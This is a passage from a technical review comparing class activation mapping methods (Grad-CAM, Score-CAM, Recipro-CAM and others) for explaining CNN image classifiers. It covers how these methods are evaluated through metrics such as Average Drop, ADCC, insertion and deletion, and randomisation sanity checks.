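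Byun and Lee's own method, Recipro-CAM, took 13.8 milliseconds, slightly less than Grad-CAM. It tests positions instead of channels. For each cell of the target layer's grid, it keeps the activations of all channels at that position, sets the rest to zero and runs only the head. The resulting class probability becomes the cell's value, and the method then rescales the map so that its values run from 0 to 1. A 7 by 7 grid needs 49 runs of the head, which the software can process together. Because Recipro-CAM needs no gradients, it also works on models exported to deployment formats such as ONNX, which often don't support a backward pass.

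On a ResNet, these runs largely reproduce a map that is available anyway. If the target layer is directly before the GAP layer, keeping only cell $(i,j)$ gives the logit

$$z_c^{(i,j)} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} + b_c = \frac{1}{Z}M_c(i,j) + b_c$$

where $b_c$ is the bias. This is the cell of the CAM map, scaled and shifted by constants. Recipro-CAM differs only because it converts the logits into probabilities, which compares the class with its rivals, and because it has no ReLU before the rescaling. The lowest cell becomes black, so a neutral cell stays visible if another cell counts against the class.

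With a nonlinear head such as VGG-16's, Recipro-CAM gives a cell that the head cannot use the same score as an empty grid, whatever the cell's activations, whereas a method with one weight per channel can highlight that cell. But testing one position at a time, like testing one channel at a time, can miss features that matter only in combination. If the network needs both an animal's head and its body to recognize the animal, testing either part alone may not raise the score.

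Cluster-CAM reduces the cost by grouping. Feng and colleagues sort the channels into a few clusters with similar activation patterns, average each cluster and use the averages as masks. The final map is

$$\beta\,\tilde{A}^{\text{best}} - (1-\beta)\,\tilde{A}^{\text{worst}}$$

where the two terms are the cluster averages with the highest and lowest class scores and $\beta$ sets their balance. This takes one pass per cluster instead of hundreds per image, but clusters with intermediate scores don't contribute at all. Grouping also doesn't solve the redundancy problem, because channels with the same evidence can be active in different places. Ears and whiskers would probably end up in different clusters.

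### A meaningless map with a nearly perfect score

Average Drop has a more basic flaw than its resemblance to Score-CAM, which is that a map with almost no information can get a nearly perfect score. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* demonstrates this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for the top left pixel, which is 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map changes almost nothing, so the network's confidence stays about the same. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% on VGG-16 and 0.38% on ResNet-50. Score-CAM, the best real method in the comparison, had 26.13% and 8.61%.

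Average Increase is no more reliable. For VGG-16, Fake-CAM raised the confidence on 45.51% of the images, compared with 24.75% for Score-CAM. Removing a single pixel changes the confidence very slightly, and almost half of these changes happened to be increases.

To penalise such maps, the same paper proposes ADCC, the combined measure that Cai later used. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities, each written here as a fraction between 0 and 1:

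$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Complexity is the overall brightness of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the maps for the full image and the masked image, rescaled from 0 to 1. A harmonic mean is low if any of its terms is low. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero despite its perfect coherency.

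The table gives ADCC as a percentage. Byun and Lee added their Recipro-CAM results to the published figures and did not rerun the other methods.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Recipro-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.52 | 75.65 | 81.66 | 80.27 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.98 | 74.24 | 77.30 | 79.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.27 | 75.86 | 78.14 | 80.84 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.40 | 76.34 | 78.55 | 81.38 |
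| ResNeXt-50 | 76.09 | 73.16 | 75.38 | 79.10 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.62 | 74.61 | 75.60 | 80.74 |

Score-CAM had a better ADCC score than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and the ResNets, but a worse one on both ResNeXts, which are related to the ResNets. On ResNeXt-50, its Average Drop was lower (7.20% against 28.06%), but its maps were nearly twice as bright, with a complexity of 46.86% against 25.57%. Saturation can't explain the reversal, because ResNets and ResNeXts have the same kind of head. The ranking changed because ADCC weighs brightness against confidence in a fixed proportion.

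A high ADCC rules out Fake-CAM, but it doesn't rule out every map that is independent of the network. A fixed bright patch in the middle of every photograph would have perfect coherency because it never changes. Suppose its complexity were 30% and it lowered confidence by 25% on average, which is conceivable for ImageNet, where the object is often near the centre. Its ADCC would then be 79.7, higher than Grad-CAM's on all six networks.

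*SVD-Fusion CAM* leaves out both Average Drop and Average Increase because of their flaws. Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2024) still used them to evaluate ScoreCAM++ in *Reliable or Deceptive?*. ScoreCAM++ replaces Score-CAM's rescaling with the function tanh, which brings all large activations close to 1, and applies tanh again when it combines the channels. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, Average Drop fell from 8.48% to 4.17%. Pushing large activations towards the same value tends to produce broad, bright maps, so the improvement may have little to do with better weights.

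### Randomising the network

Another test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the new heatmap with the original at each stage. A map that barely changes once all the learned weights have been replaced cannot explain what the network learned.

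In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both checks because their maps changed each time. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights became random. Those maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM in their studies with human participants.

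Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that Grad-CAM's channel weights are good. Inception-v3, the main test network, ends in a global average pooling layer and one linear layer. Randomizing the linear layer also randomizes Grad-CAM's channel weights, so the map is practically guaranteed to change into a different mixture of the same channels. A method that reversed the sign of every channel weight would pass just as easily, although it would highlight the evidence against the class.

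A method can pass these checks and still highlight the wrong parts of an image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau note in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* that Grad-CAM passes them, but they found in an experiment that it highlights parts of the image that a network cannot use.

The outcome also depends on how one compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, structural similarity and a comparison of edges. On Inception-v3, Grad-CAM's scores for structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, stayed among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed, perhaps partly because coarse, smooth maps look alike even when their peaks move. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the sign of the values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept it.

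*SVD-Fusion CAM* repeated the check on 60 brain scans with five sets of random weights. The figures below are absolute rank correlations between the original map and the map produced after randomizing only the classifier at the end of the network, so lower values mean the map depends more on the classifier.

| Method | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 |
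| XGrad-CAM | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 |

Eigen-CAM uses no gradients and combines the channels by their main pattern of activation (the first principal component). Its map doesn't depend on the classifier or the chosen class, so its correlation must be 1. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both drop negative gradients, which is consistent with their high correlations. A map with only positive weights tends to be bright wherever the layer is active, whatever the classifier has learned. When more layers were random, the gradient-based methods other than LayerCAM had similar correlations, between about 0.26 and 0.36, with differences smaller than the variation between random draws.

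The comparison did not include Score-CAM, whose weights are also all positive. Wang and colleagues report that it passes the check, but they support this with example maps rather than measurements. They also observed that Score-CAM can locate objects well even when the network classifies badly, and show an example from a VGG-16 with 22.0% accuracy. They present this as a strength, but it may equally mean that the map's layout comes mostly from the activations and only slightly from the class score.

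Yang and colleagues object to the check because it changes the network. If the maps then differ, either the altered network or an unreliable method could be the cause. They raise a related objection to deletion tests, which feed the network images unlike its training data. Retraining on such images would make them familiar, but it would also change the network. The check can still identify unsuitable methods, because a map that stays the same for a trained and a random network can't explain what training achieved. The objection is stronger when researchers use the size of the change to rank the methods that pass. Nobody knows how much a correct map should change when part of the network becomes random, so a lower correlation is not necessarily better.

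### Does any ranking hold across networks?

The most consistent result in Score-CAM's favour comes from *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, where Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM on both insertion and deletion for all six networks. The insertion scores, as percentages, were as follows.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 19.56 | 36.60 | 47.00 |
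| ResNet-18 | 41.47 | 44.80 | 46.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.48 | 53.51 | 54.16 |
| ResNet-101 | 47.47 | 56.65 | 59.57 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 50.30 | 56.05 | 57.92 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 61.04 | 62.90 | 63.61 |

Score-CAM's improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from avoiding gradients. Grad-CAM++ uses gradients and still achieved 72% to 89% of that improvement on the ResNets and ResNeXts, and 62% on VGG-16. Both methods suppress negative evidence, which helps a map cover the whole object.

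Grad-CAM's result on VGG-16 also looks suspicious. Fake-CAM, whose maps contain no information, scored 35.70 there, 16 points better than Grad-CAM. Wang and colleagues found a far smaller gap between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM on the same network, 0.357 against 0.386. Buono and colleagues found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of Grad-CAM++ on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The target layer or the software may have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage in the larger study.

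Mitra and colleagues tested the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs under the same conditions. On ResNet-18, Score-CAM had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM, 8.48% against 9.77%. On VGG-19, Score-CAM was slightly worse, 12.75% against 12.51%, and XGrad-CAM beat both at 11.43%. If Score-CAM's advantage came from avoiding saturation, it should have appeared on VGG-19, which has hidden layers in its head, rather than on ResNet-18. When they fine-tuned both networks to distinguish cats from dogs, Score-CAM had the lower Average Drop on both, so the ranking on VGG-19 also depended on the data.

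*CASE* (2025), which introduces a contrastive method of the same name, removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the fall in confidence on four networks. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from CASE on any of them. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, Score-CAM did not differ significantly from CASE either, but Ablation-CAM did worse. According to the text, Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM caused significantly larger falls than CASE on VGG. The printed numbers are hard to reconcile with this. Grad-CAM++ differs significantly from CASE on only one network, where its average fall was 0.102. Grad-CAM's average fall on that network was 0.133, which did not differ significantly from CASE's. Grad-CAM++, at least, therefore probably caused a smaller fall than CASE.

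*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compares Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and a new method on ConvNeXt-Base, using photographs of birds and pets. Score-CAM's maps overlapped best with the animals' outlines, but the new method had the best insertion and deletion scores. The paper suggests that a network may need only a few distinctive parts of an animal, so a map that marks just those parts can be more faithful while covering less of the body.

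Score-CAM's broad coverage can include things other than the predicted object. In one photograph from the original Score-CAM paper, ResNet-50 recognises a kite, a bird of prey, with a probability of 97.46%. Byun and Lee found that Grad-CAM++ and Recipro-CAM highlight the kite, while Score-CAM also highlights a pigeon. In another photograph, which the network misclassifies as a pelican, Score-CAM's brightest area is the surface of a lake. Byun and Lee chose these examples to promote their own method, so the examples illustrate a possible failure but don't show how common it is.

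Other methods that don't use gradients as weights can do considerably worse than Grad-CAM. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports an insertion score of 0.640 for Eigen-CAM and 0.837 for Grad-CAM. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how much of each map's norm fell in a region that the network cannot use. The share was 22.7% for Grad-CAM and 51.7% for Eigen-CAM, which is more than a uniform map would put there. It was 32.7% for Opti-CAM, which adjusts the channel weights for each image until the masked image gets a high class score.

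Across these studies, no ranking holds for all architectures and measures. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that the faithfulness of CAM methods varies across networks and settings, although it rates Score-CAM above most others. *CAMBench-QR* (2025), a benchmark built on QR codes, concludes from earlier evaluations that no single method dominates. Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers but did not rank the methods on a single scale, because researchers often measure faithfulness, localisation and computational requirements under different protocols.

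Computation time also limits the evidence. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, one of the most recent comparisons, times Score-CAM but leaves it out of the main comparison because it is too slow, so that comparison can't show whether Score-CAM's extra passes produce a better map.
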